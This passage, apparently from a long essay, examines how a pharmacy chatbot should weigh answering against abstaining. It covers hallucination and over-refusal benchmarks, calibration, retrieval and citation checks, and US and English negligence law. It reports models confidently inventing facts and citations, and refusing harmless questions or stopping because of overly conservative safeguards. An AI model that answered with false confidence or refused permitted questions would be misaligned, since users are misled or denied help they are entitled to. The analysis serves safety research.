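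*ALTSTEER* (2026) extends the idea more cautiously by keeping the refusal but steering the model to add an explanation and safer alternatives. That would suit the customer who asked about opioids better than the man on warfarin, who needs a clear "no" about the ibuprofen.

### How sure the chatbot should be

The rule for abstaining comes from comparing the value of answering with the value of staying silent. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits it to work by Chow in 1970. Suppose a right answer is worth B to the user, a wrong one costs L, and no answer is worth nothing. If the chance of being right is p, the average value of answering is

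pB − (1 − p)L.

Answering is worthwhile only if this is more than zero, which means that pB must be greater than (1 − p)L. Adding pL to both sides gives p(B + L) > L, so the chatbot should answer only if

p > L / (L + B).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold for answering is 50%. If a right answer about a painkiller does 1 unit of good and a wrong one does 99 units of harm, because it can put someone in the hospital, the threshold is 99/100, or 99%. Even an answer with a 95% chance of being right would then do more harm than good, with an average net harm of 4 units (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 99 = −4).

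The threshold also depends on which answer the chatbot is about to give. A wrong "yes" can cause a bleed, while a wrong "no" mostly leaves the man with a sore back until he asks someone else. If a wrong "no" does only about as much harm as a right one does good, its threshold is 50%. The chatbot could therefore reasonably advise against a combination on evidence far too weak to justify approving it.

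### Why models guess instead

Many of the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing over abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Such an exam sets L at zero, so the threshold is also zero and the best strategy is always to guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

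Guessing matters most for obscure facts. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that a model will make errors after its first stage of training even if all its training data is true. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The same problem may affect questions about interactions between two rarely prescribed drugs, which few documents discuss. Later training can teach the model to abstain on such questions, but this may lower its benchmark scores.

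The same researchers tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), giving 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models of late 2025. They also tried a simple precaution, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. For GPT-5, their scores imply that wrong answers fell from 44% of questions to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the safer version lower, even though a pharmacy would be much better off with 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

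Their proposed remedy is to state the penalty in the question itself, so that a model has the information to adjust. If a right answer scores 1, a confidence threshold of 75% corresponds to a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, and 90% to a penalty of 9. When the researchers stated the penalty, the models abstained more as it rose, but not nearly enough. At both penalties, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored worse than a program that replied "I don't know" to everything.

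Changing the benchmarks would probably help, but I doubt they are the only cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also lists training on human ratings as a cause, since it can reward a confident answer whether or not it is correct. Firms that want popular chatbots would still have a reason to make them sound sure.

### When the confidence is wrong

The rule depends on p, which nobody can observe directly. A developer can estimate p from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, by asking the model in a separate step whether its answer is right, or by generating several answers and checking whether they agree. Comparing answers can catch errors that change from one attempt to the next, but a model can repeat the same misconception every time. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that wrong answers need not come from random guessing.

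Whichever method the developer uses, its confidence figures must be well calibrated: answers given with 99% confidence should be right 99% of the time. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives 1,000 answers about medicines with 99.5% confidence, which is above the 99% threshold. Only about 5 should be wrong, but if such answers are right only 95% of the time, about 50 will be. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 99, the expected total falls from a gain of 500 points to a loss of 4,000. Calibration errors can easily defeat a high threshold because only one percentage point separates 99% from certainty.

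The chatbot's error rate is also hard to check. The pharmacy would need about 300 answers in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. It would have to repeat the test for any group of questions on which the chatbot might perform differently, such as those about children or rare drugs.

Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models by stating the confidence threshold in the prompt. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% slightly lowered abstention, by less than one percentage point. These models hardly responded to the stakes, but they are far weaker than the ones people use as chatbots, and the leading models in the *Nature* paper did respond. Still, a pharmacy shouldn't assume that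 a chatbot told to "answer only if you are 99% sure" will follow that instruction.

A more dependable method is to have a separate program apply the threshold, after calibrating the model's confidence on questions with known answers. But the calibration may not carry over to new subjects. When Moon calibrated on general trivia and tested on questions that included many obscure topics, the program did worse at the 75% threshold than if it had never answered. A pharmacy that calibrated its chatbot on the hundred most common drugs could have the same problem with less common ones.

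### How often models abstain

The usual starting point is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta's researchers with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others leave out essential information. In one example, a dog's owner has a prescription for 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, but doesn't mention its weight, so the best reply is to ask what the dog weighs.

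One study tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, which are now old. On a set of medical questions with missing information, the main models almost never abstained. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average, and some models invented the missing facts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often had internal signals that a problem was unsolvable but answered it anyway. If so, part of the fault lies in what training rewards, which developers can change. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) tries to do this by training a model to give "I don't know" as its final answer.

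Newer models differ widely in how often they abstain. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. When the right answer was among the choices, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, three Claude models abstained 36% to 49% of the time, and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. The researchers then replaced the right answer with a wrong one, which made abstaining the correct response, but abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for only two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which each rose by about 11 points.

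Wilcox and colleagues count abstaining as a mistake when the right answer is among the options. That seems too harsh, because a model that can't recall an obscure paper has good reason to abstain. Judging by its scores, ChatGPT Astra was right about nine times in ten when it chose an answer from a list containing the right one. But when every option was wrong, it still chose one about a quarter of the time.

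The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual recall that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalize abstention. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported at its launch that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of questions right and has a net score of 67, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong. This is a large improvement on Claude Fable 5.1, which got 67% right and about 24% wrong on an earlier set of questions.

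Even so, when Fable 5.2 doesn't produce the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Two Gemini 4 models do so only 4% of the time. But this rate can be misleading, because a model that abstains on nearly everything will also do well on it, and a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, comes third. Net scores deduct only as much for a wrong answer as they add for a right one. If the deduction were 99 times as large, Fable 5.2 would gain 79 points on every hundred questions and lose nearly 1,200. These are hard questions that test memory, and a pharmacy chatbot with a drug database should do much better on its own subject.

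### How often models refuse safe questions

XSTest, one of the first benchmarks for over-refusal, contains safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. OR-Bench is a larger benchmark of the same kind. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, the classic tests are now close to saturated, so they no longer reveal much about current models. A harder subset of OR-Bench is still informative. A classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts in that subset before Claude Opus 5 could answer, and the model refused another 6.2%. Counting only the model's own refusals would therefore miss nearly three-quarters of the total.

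Searching for standard refusal phrases can also overcount refusals. In a wider set of prompts, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while a judge that considered the whole reply put it at 20.9%. The model often began with what looked like a refusal and then answered the question.

A model can have a high overall score even if it refuses many questions in a few subjects. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes tests in which another model attempted any question that Claude Fable 5 refused. Counting those refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.1% to 74.9%, but it lowered accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%. A pharmacy that relied on the overall score could buy a model that refuses many of its customers' questions.

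The form of a question also affects whether a model refuses it. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), every model that accepts spoken questions refused some harmless ones, and Gemini-2.5 did so 66% of the time on average. Refusal rates fell when the researchers added a written description of the background. Such refusals could affect people who phone a pharmacy's automated line because they find typing hard.

A low refusal rate isn't necessarily better. If a tenth of the questions are dangerous, a model that refuses exactly those has the same refusal rate as one that refuses a tenth of all questions at random. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested whether 19 models refuse the right biology prompts. It notes that developers now compete to advertise fewer false refusals, but that there is no shared evidence for these claims in scientific work. A model with a low error rate can also be too cautious. In *Relay-Bench*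 (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 gave the fewest wrong answers of three models, but it also stopped on every encoded problem in one group, which the researchers attribute to overly conservative safeguards.

Most of these prompts are borderline by design, so the results can't show how often a chatbot refuses an ordinary question about ibuprofen. Comparable over-refusal figures for Fable 5.2 don't seem to be public yet.

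### Where refused users go next

The pharmacy could easily build a blanket refusal by blocking every message that mentions a medicine. But people who ask about a drug have often already decided to take something, and a refusal may send them to a friend, an online forum or a less careful chatbot. Supporters of targeted refusals draw on harm reduction, a public-health approach to making risky behavior less dangerous without first requiring people to stop. On this view, the chatbot should withhold the most dangerous details, such as a dose for a harmful combination, but still explain the danger and where to get help. They also want it to avoid scolding, since people who fear judgment may already be avoiding doctors.

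The argument is plausible, but its supporters acknowledge a large gap in the evidence, and the belief that blanket refusals are safer has no better support. No published study has measured how often leading chatbots refuse questions about drugs, where people turn afterward, or whether they fare better after a refusal or a careful answer.

Some wrong answers are also worse than no answer. Few sources would probably have given Sam Nelson worse advice than ChatGPT allegedly did. In the Oxford experiment, chatbot users made no better decisions than people who used their normal sources, so sending users back to those sources may do less harm than the displacement argument assumes. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment did not study people whom a chatbot had just turned away.

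The two sides disagree about the value of not answering. The abstention rule assumed it was zero, but not answering can help or harm, depending on what the user does next. If its value is A, the chatbot should answer only when pB − (1 − p)L is greater than A, so the threshold for p becomes (L + A) / (L + B). The table keeps the benefit of a right answer (B) at 1 and the loss from a wrong one (L) at 99, and uses invented values for A.

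| What the user does without an answer | Value of silence (A) | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a pharmacist on duty | +0.5 | 99.5% |
| Leaves the ibuprofen in the cupboard | 0 | 99% |
| Follows a forum that is sometimes badly wrong | −20 | 79% |

Supporters of targeted refusals believe A is often well below zero, while supporters of blanket refusals believe it is close to zero or above. A probably varies a great deal between users. The man on warfarin can talk to the pharmacist at three in the afternoon, but late at night he may have only the forum.

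Researchers could measure this with an experiment like the Oxford one. They could give people a scripted problem, randomly assign the chatbot to refuse, answer in part or answer fully, and let people consult any other source before deciding. A firm could also ask users the next day what they did after a refusal, though many wouldn't reply.

Until someone does this, targeted refusals seem the better default for a pharmacy, mainly because they let its chatbot answer part of a question. If the chatbot has very high confidence that the man shouldn't combine ibuprofen with warfarin but low confidence about which painkiller would suit him, it can warn him about the combination and abstain on the choice of painkiller.

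### Whether a refusal can be negligent

A firm that refuses to answer starts from a strong legal position, because US and English law generally don't require people to help strangers, and a refusal often leaves the user no worse off than if the chatbot hadn't existed. The duty of care sometimes even requires refusal, as with the Indiana pharmacist who should have stopped refilling a dangerous prescription.

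The position weakens when people rely on a service for urgent help. In *Wilmington General Hospital v. Manlove* (1961), a nurse at a private hospital's emergency ward turned away a sick baby, who died later that day. Delaware's highest court held that a hospital could be liable for refusing help in an unmistakable emergency if the patient had relied on its established custom of providing it. People lose time by going to a place that turns them away. The same could be true of a chatbot that a pharmacy advertises for urgent questions about medicines, especially if the pharmacy has closed its telephone line. Reliance would be harder to show for a general chatbot that isn't advertised for urgent help.

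In *Darnley v. Croydon Health Services* (2018), a man went to an emergency department in England with a head injury. The receptionist told him that he would wait up to four or five hours but not that a nurse would see him within 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes and later suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court held that the hospital had breached its duty by giving him misleading information about the wait. Nobody expected the receptionist to diagnose the man, but he needed accurate information about how to get care.

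That seems a sensible standard for a chatbot that refuses medical questions. Suppose the man on warfarin has already taken the ibuprofen and writes that his stools are black. "I can't discuss medicines" may leave him thinking he can wait until the pharmacy opens. The pharmacy could easily add, "Black stools can be a sign of bleeding. Get emergency care now." If a classifier blocks his question before the model replies, the fixed message shown instead could include general emergency advice, which someone would have to write only once. A court would probably find it hard to excuse omitting such advice.

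The man on warfarin would still have to prove causation. In *Barnett v. Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), three night watchmen went to an English hospital after drinking tea that made them vomit. The doctor on duty didn't examine them and told them to go home and see their own doctors. One died of arsenic poisoning. The judge found that the doctor had been negligent, but the widow lost because her husband would probably have died even with prompt treatment. The man on warfarin would have a better case if earlier treatment could have limited his bleeding and he would have gone to the hospital if told to.

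Under the abstention rule, a firm has a weak excuse if it says its chatbot stayed silent because it couldn't tell whether a symptom was serious. If urgent advice does 99 units of good when it is right and 1 unit of harm when it sends someone on an unnecessary trip, the chatbot should give it whenever the chance that it is right exceeds 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. An unnecessary trip to the hospital can be a greater burden than this assumes, and users would soon ignore a chatbot that sent everyone there. But when a man on a blood thinner reports black stools, the chance that he needs urgent care is far above any reasonable threshold.

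## Preventing the error and correcting it once it is known

A pharmacy that relies on warnings and refusals accepts that its chatbot will sometimes give wrong information about medicines. It could also make these errors rarer by changing how the chatbot produces its answers, and correct each error once somebody reports it. Product liability law generally expects a manufacturer to make a product safer, where it reasonably can, before relying on a warning.

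### Safer design before a warning

The Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) concerned a worker who was fitting a 16-inch tire to a 16.5-inch wheel rim when the tire exploded. A label on the tire warned against ever doing this, with a drawing of a man flying through the air, but he thought the rim was a 16-inch one. He argued that Goodrich should have used a stronger bead, the bundle of steel wire that holds a tire to its rim, and made no complaint about the label. Competitors had been using a stronger bead since the early 1980s, and Goodrich switched to one a year after making his tire. Goodrich replied that the tire was safe for anyone who followed the label, but the court upheld the verdict against the company.

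The judges relied on a comment in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a newer summary of US product liability law, under which a manufacturer that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so if a warning would leave a significant part of the risk in place. A warning is not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". It may never reach some users, and others may be distracted or have little motivation to follow it. The Restatement's example is a garbage collector who slips and loses his foot in the truck's compactor. He could have read the warning sign on the truck every day and still slipped, but a guard might have prevented the injury.

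Warnings still count as one factor in whether a design is reasonably safe, and an adequate warning is normally enough if no safer design is feasible. Twerski and Henderson (2015), in *Fixing Failure to Warn*, explain that most US courts require the claimant to identify a specific alternative design that was available when the product went on sale and would have reduced or prevented the injury. The alternative can't be a different kind of product. The man on warfarin could propose a check for drug interactions, but he couldn't argue that the pharmacy should have offered a telephone line instead of a chatbot.

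One objection is that nobody can make speech safe the way a guard makes a saw safe. A saw guard covers the blade whatever the carpenter is cutting, but a safeguard against false sentences has to distinguish them from true ones, and it will sometimes let a false one through or stop a true one. Tone recounts a related worry from the judges in the mushroom case, who asked whether any author would want to write about cutting trees or keeping bees at the risk of paying for readers' injuries.

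This objection is strong for open-ended questions but much weaker for drug interactions, because pharmacists already have tables of dangerous pairs. A program can look up two drugs in a table almost as mechanically as a guard covers a blade. The principle also requires a firm to do only what it reasonably can, so a lot depends on how well particular checks work.

### Retrieving sources before answering

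Before answering, many chatbots can search a collection of documents, such as the web or the pharmacy's own leaflets, for passages that match the question. The model then writes its answer with those passages included in its input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It helps most with facts that the model never learned well or that have changed since its training.

*RAG-X* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which retrieval multiplied the odds of success on medical tasks by 1.35. At that ratio, a model that was right 80% of the time without retrieval would be right about 84% of the time with it.

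The gain is limited partly because the search can bring back the wrong passages. According to *Ruling Out to Rule In* (2026), the relevance of what systems retrieve on medical benchmarks can be as low as 22%. A search on ibuprofen and back pain might find an accurate page that recommends ibuprofen but never mentions warfarin.

Retrieving bad passages can make a model's answers worse than retrieving none. In *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026), a model wrote chest X-ray reports using earlier reports on other patients. Its score for clinical accuracy rose from 0.20 to 0.40 when the earlier reports were relevant, but fell to 0.04 when they were clinically mismatched. Even when the earlier reports were relevant, 95% of the new reports copied at least eight consecutive words from them that weren't in the correct report. A pharmacy should therefore test how its chatbot responds when the search fails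 as well as when it works.

### Checking links and quotations

Models sometimes cite sources that don't exist. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), about 55% of responses contained a reference that the researchers couldn't find in any of four indexes. The rate ranged from 10% to 98% across models, so a firm can avoid much of this problem by choosing its model carefully.

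Links are easy to check automatically. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined ten models and research agents, all now old. Between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they gave had probably never existed, since the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had no copy of them. When three models were given a tool for testing links, their share of dead links fell from between 5% and 16% to under 1%, though another figure in the paper suggests nearly 2% of GPT-5.1's final links were still invented. A weaker model used the tool but kept proposing links that it had already flagged as dead.

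A program can check a quotation by searching the cited page for the exact words, which seems safer than asking another AI. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could detect legal citations that pointed to the wrong page. When GPT-5 wrongly approved a difficult citation that came with a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the cited page 92% of the time. About two-thirds of all wrong approvals by the models included a claim that the page "expressly states" or directly supports the point.

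Even a genuine quotation may not support the claim attached to it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) looked at medical claims whose quotations had passed an exact-match check. The quotations supported 36% to 79% of the claims by a strict standard, depending on the model, and 87% to nearly all of them by a lenient one. If a leaflet describes ibuprofen as "suitable for most adults", a chatbot can quote it exactly and still be wrong to tell a man taking warfarin that he can use it.

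Human authors also misreport their sources. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) cites an earlier manual check that found an error rate of about 25%, with roughly half of the errors major.

### Comparing the answer with its sources

A better check is whether the cited page supports the sentence that cites it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with web links. For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. These support rates may be slightly too low, because the researchers assumed that a link at the end of a passage covered every unlinked sentence before it.

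More searching made the reports less accurate. The sources supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims when it could make only two tool calls (searches and similar steps), but only 17% when it could make up to 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. For questions about medicines, a pharmacy would probably do better with one reliable source than with many web pages.

The best-known figures concern Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. The New York Times asked the AI company Oumi to run questions from SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions, through Google search in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The newspaper's article, reprinted in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, while the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from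 37% to 56%.

The company's own account, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), differs slightly: the 37% and 56% are shares of all answers, including wrong ones, to the 158 questions that Oumi could compare across both dates. In a larger sample of 1,609 answers from the newer system, 91% were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. About 57% of the correct answers therefore lacked full support, so the newspaper's figure is about right for February, but the evidence for a rise since October is much weaker.

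"Unsupported" also sounds worse than it is, because a single unsupported claim put a whole answer in that group, and an unsupported claim can still be true. Of the individual claims, 67% had support.

Google replied that the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Webb answers that Gemini models score within about 3% on a corrected version made by Google. This answers the complaint about errors fairly well, but not the one about real searches. Oumi also couldn't see exactly what text Google's model had read, so some claims may have had support elsewhere on the page. Oumi was also advertising the software it used to judge the answers, though it checked a small sample by hand.

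Even if Google is right about all this, a link is a weak way to check an answer. In response to a question about when Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview linked to the organization's website, which lists him, but reported no record of his induction. For a question about when Bob Marley's home became a museum, it gave the wrong year and linked to three pages. One had no date, another was vague, and the third gave two different years. A careful reader who clicked the links could have corrected the answer about Ma but not the one about Marley. Google has both the answer and the linked pages before any reader does, so it is much better placed to compare them.

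### Vetted databases and human review

For high-risk subjects, a firm can check answers against an expert-verified database. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tried this with 160 questions about heart disease. GPT-5.4 first answered from memory. The system then split each answer into claims, compared them with 627 hand-checked records from European treatment guidelines, and rewrote any claim that seemed to contradict a record.

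This reduced genuine errors in the final answers to 1.7%. But when the researchers reviewed all 606 claims that the checker had flagged on its first pass, only 284 were real hallucinations. The checker was wrong about most of the others. The rewriting also introduced 35% of the genuine errors in the final answers.

A single run caught 36% to 41% of the known errors, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. This is roughly the gain expected if each run missed errors at random, so repeating the check seems worthwhile. Some errors still went undetected. A doctor who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the system's verdicts put the rate of missed errors at about 3%.

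The pharmacy has an easier task because its program can find "ibuprofen" in the question and "warfarin" in the customer's record, then look up the pair without interpreting a guideline. If the database lists a serious interaction, the program can replace the chatbot's answer with text that a pharmacist wrote. It would still miss a misspelled brand name, a herbal tea that isn't in the database, or a blood thinner that the man bought elsewhere and never mentioned.

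Human review is too slow for every reply, but pharmacists could approve stock answers to the most common dangerous questions and read a sample of conversations each week. They could also take over a chat when the database and the model disagree. People catch problems that automatic checks miss. The doctor who reviewed Masimov and colleagues' 160 questions corrected 40 of them, although an automatic checker had already screened the AI-drafted set. But human reviewers can also make mistakes. Even after 20 hours of training, the physicians followed the errors planted in ChatGPT's answers. Showing the reviewer the database entry next to the draft answer would probably help.

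### Legal proposals for safer design

*Large Libel Models?* (Volokh, 2023) proposes some of these checks as precautions a court might expect of a careful company. Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, was writing about defamation, but several of his ideas apply to other false answers. In *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he suggests checking that every quotation appears in the training data. If that is impractical, the chatbot could stop using quotation marks, which readers take to mean that the words are real.

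He also suggests having the system recheck serious allegations automatically. When he asked ChatGPT for law professors who had been convicted of crimes, its answer included a professor it said had been accused of plagiarism. When he asked for details, ChatGPT withdrew the claim. A user who stopped after the first answer would not have seen the correction.

Checking quotations against the cited page now seems better than checking them against the training data, which also contains misquotations. Removing the quotation marks might protect someone's reputation a little, but it doesn't make a sentence more accurate, and it wouldn't have helped the man on warfarin, who was harmed by a "yes" that wasn't presented as a quotation. Having the model recheck its answer applies more directly to medical questions, though a model that has learned something false may repeat it. Checking against a separate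 database is safer where one exists.

In *Bots Behaving Badly*, Brown turns to design defects because defamation law depends heavily on the speaker's state of mind, which is hard to assess for a chatbot. Besides the defects already mentioned (false training data, no testing and no steps to prevent invented answers), she lists favoring sensational content over accuracy.

The man on warfarin could most easily prove the failure to take steps against invented answers, because he can name the missing database check and show that it would have caught the error. If he blamed the training data, he would have to show that cleaner data would have changed this particular answer, which is hard because models make mistakes even after training on true text. To prove a preference for sensational content, he would probably need the company's internal documents. Failing to test can be evidence of carelessness,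 though it isn't really a design. Volokh cites a California case in which a manufacturer's failure to consider a type of injury could count as evidence of a design defect.

In a Jotwell review of Brown's article, Margot Kaminski doubts that the theory would survive the Supreme Court's recent insistence on proof of the speaker's state of mind, as in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threats. Her doubt concerns defamation and seems less serious for a claim over a physical injury such as a bleeding stomach.

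### Blocking a known falsehood

Volokh's other proposal applies once someone has told the company about a false statement. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, he calls it notice-and-blocking. The company would keep a table of statements it knows to be false, and a filter would check each answer against the table before the user saw it. The company wouldn't need to retrain the model. Volokh accepts that the filter would miss some versions of the falsehood and block some innocent sentences. He would require only reasonable steps, but the company would have to prove that it couldn't build a workable filter.

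The pharmacy would run into both problems. Suppose it learns that its chatbot has been telling people "ibuprofen is safe with warfarin". Its engineers could block that exact phrase or any reply that contains both drug names.

| Sentence in the reply | True? | Block on the exact phrase | Block on both drug names |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ibuprofen is safe with warfarin." | No | Stops it | Stops it |
| "You can take Advil while you're on Coumadin." | No | Misses it | Misses it |
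| "It's a myth that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin." | Yes | Stops it | Stops it |
| "Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin." | Yes | Lets it through | Stops it |

Blocking both names suppresses the warning that the man needs. The engineers could add brand names to catch the sentence about Advil, but that would also suppress more of the true warnings. A second model could check the meaning of each reply, though about half of what Masimov and colleagues' checker flagged was not a hallucination.

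For medicines, replacing the reply is better than blocking it. If the filter shows the pharmacist's warning whenever both drugs appear, a false alarm does little harm, because the customer still gets correct advice. Replacement is harder in defamation cases, because a company that has blocked an invented conviction often has nothing useful to put in its place.

### After a report of a dangerous error

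Suppose a woman tells a pharmacy that its chatbot approved ibuprofen for her father, who takes warfarin. Staff should save the whole conversation, the model's version and instructions, and any documents it retrieved. Without these records, they may never find out what went wrong. They should also temporarily block the answer that day, without waiting to understand the cause.

The engineers then need to reproduce the error, which can take many attempts because the same question can get different answers. If the false "yes" appears once in every 50 replies, engineers who ask 50 times have a 36% chance of never seeing it. They would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Five correct replies are therefore a poor reason to close the report.

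The lasting fix depends on the cause. If the database had no entry for the pair, someone has to add one. If the search found the wrong leaflet, the engineers should change the search. If the model misread the right leaflet, they may need to add a check on its answers. The pharmacy should also tell the developer, since other pharmacies may be renting the same model.

Retesting should cover brand names, misspellings, other languages and true answers that the fix might have suppressed. The pharmacy should repeat these tests whenever the developer updates the model. It isn't enough for the false answer to stop appearing. A Munich court found that a risk of repetition remained after Google's false statements had disappeared, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

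The pharmacy should search its logs for other customers who got the same answer, starting with those who have a blood thinner on record, and send them a blunt message: "On Saturday our assistant told you that you could take ibuprofen with warfarin. That was wrong. Stop the ibuprofen, keep taking your warfarin, and call us today. If you have black stools or are vomiting blood, get emergency care now." The man in the example took the tablets for five days, so a message on the second day could have spared him some or all of the bleeding. The operator of a general chatbot may not have its users' phone numbers, but it can show them the correction when they next open the app.

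Speed matters more in correcting dangerous AI answers than in most defamation disputes. Ifrah Law describes an early dispute in which ChatGPT had falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian, went to prison over a bribery scheme that he had reported. His lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to fix the error, which would be far too long for a dangerous answer about medicines.

### Why notice changes the legal position

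Before the woman wrote, the pharmacy knew only that some of its chatbot's answers would be wrong. Now it knows of a specific error and can foresee in detail the next injury from the same answer. The precaution is also easier, because staff only have to fix a known error instead of searching for it among millions of replies. Both facts make doing nothing harder to defend as reasonable.

In defamation, notice can also change whether the company is legally at fault. A company that keeps repeating a statement after learning that it is false is acting knowingly or recklessly, which is what a public official has to prove. Volokh compares AI companies to bookstores, which can be liable once they know that a book on their shelves contains a particular libel, even though they didn't write it. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* advises companies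 that courts will probably treat inaction after notice as evidence of recklessness.

Notice of a danger doesn't guarantee a finding of gross negligence, though. Goodrich had faced 34 other lawsuits over mismatched tires, and the jury in the Texas case found it grossly negligent. An appeals court still threw out the punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, because it saw no evidence of gross negligence.

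Some reports will be mistaken or self-serving. A supplement maker might complain about a true statement that its product increases bleeding. Volokh wouldn't expect an AI company to investigate every dispute in which a credible source makes an allegation and its subject denies it. Disputes about drug interactions are usually easier to resolve, because a pharmacist can look up most interactions in a few minutes.

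Volokh also argues that reasonable blocking after notice should be enough to avoid liability for *knowing* defamation. Blocking after notice wouldn't protect the pharmacy from a negligence claim over the first injury, because the pharmacy didn't need a customer's letter to learn about such a well-known interaction.

Courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as recklessness, so making errors hard to report may not protect a firm that wants to avoid notice of them. In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), a newspaper had access to tapes that could have cleared the man it was accusing, and nobody there listened to them. A firm that left an inbox full of complaints about the same drug combination unread would look much like that newspaper.

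## Weighing the precautions against their costs

Nearly every precaution described so far would prevent some injuries, but negligence law requires only reasonable care. Having a pharmacist read every reply, for example, would probably catch most false answers but might cost more than the whole service is worth. A court therefore has to weigh the injuries a precaution would have prevented against the burdens it would have imposed, including those on people who would have received a correct answer.

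### The Learned Hand formula

The best-known version of this comparison comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a Second Circuit appeal about a barge that sank in New York Harbor. In January 1944, a row of six barges broke loose after a tug's crew carelessly adjusted the ropes. One, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in her hull. Two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking. Her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier without a good excuse. When her owner sought compensation, the other companies argued that the owner had been careless too.

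Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. Suppose a barge has a 1% chance of breaking loose on a given day and would then cause $50,000 of damage. The expected damage is $500 a day, so the owner should pay $100 a day for an attendant who would prevent it, but needn't pay $600.

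Hand used no figures in the case of the *Anna C*. He thought an accident was fairly likely because the harbor was busy with wartime traffic and crews were constantly moving barges in and out. The burden was modest because he required an attendant only during daylight working hours, adding that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

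Most precautions remove only part of a risk. In its marginal form, the formula compares the extra burden of a precaution with the extra harm it prevents. If the precaution lowers the probability of injury from P₁ to P₂, the firm should take it when

B < (P₁ − P₂)L.

If a barge's expected damage is $500 a day, an attendant who would prevent half of it is worth up to $250 a day. The legal economists whom Grady discusses in *The American Negligence Rule* similarly define conduct as negligent if it lacks a precaution worth its cost. Under that definition, a pharmacy that left out a check for drug interactions that was worth its cost couldn't defend the omission by pointing to its other spending on safety.

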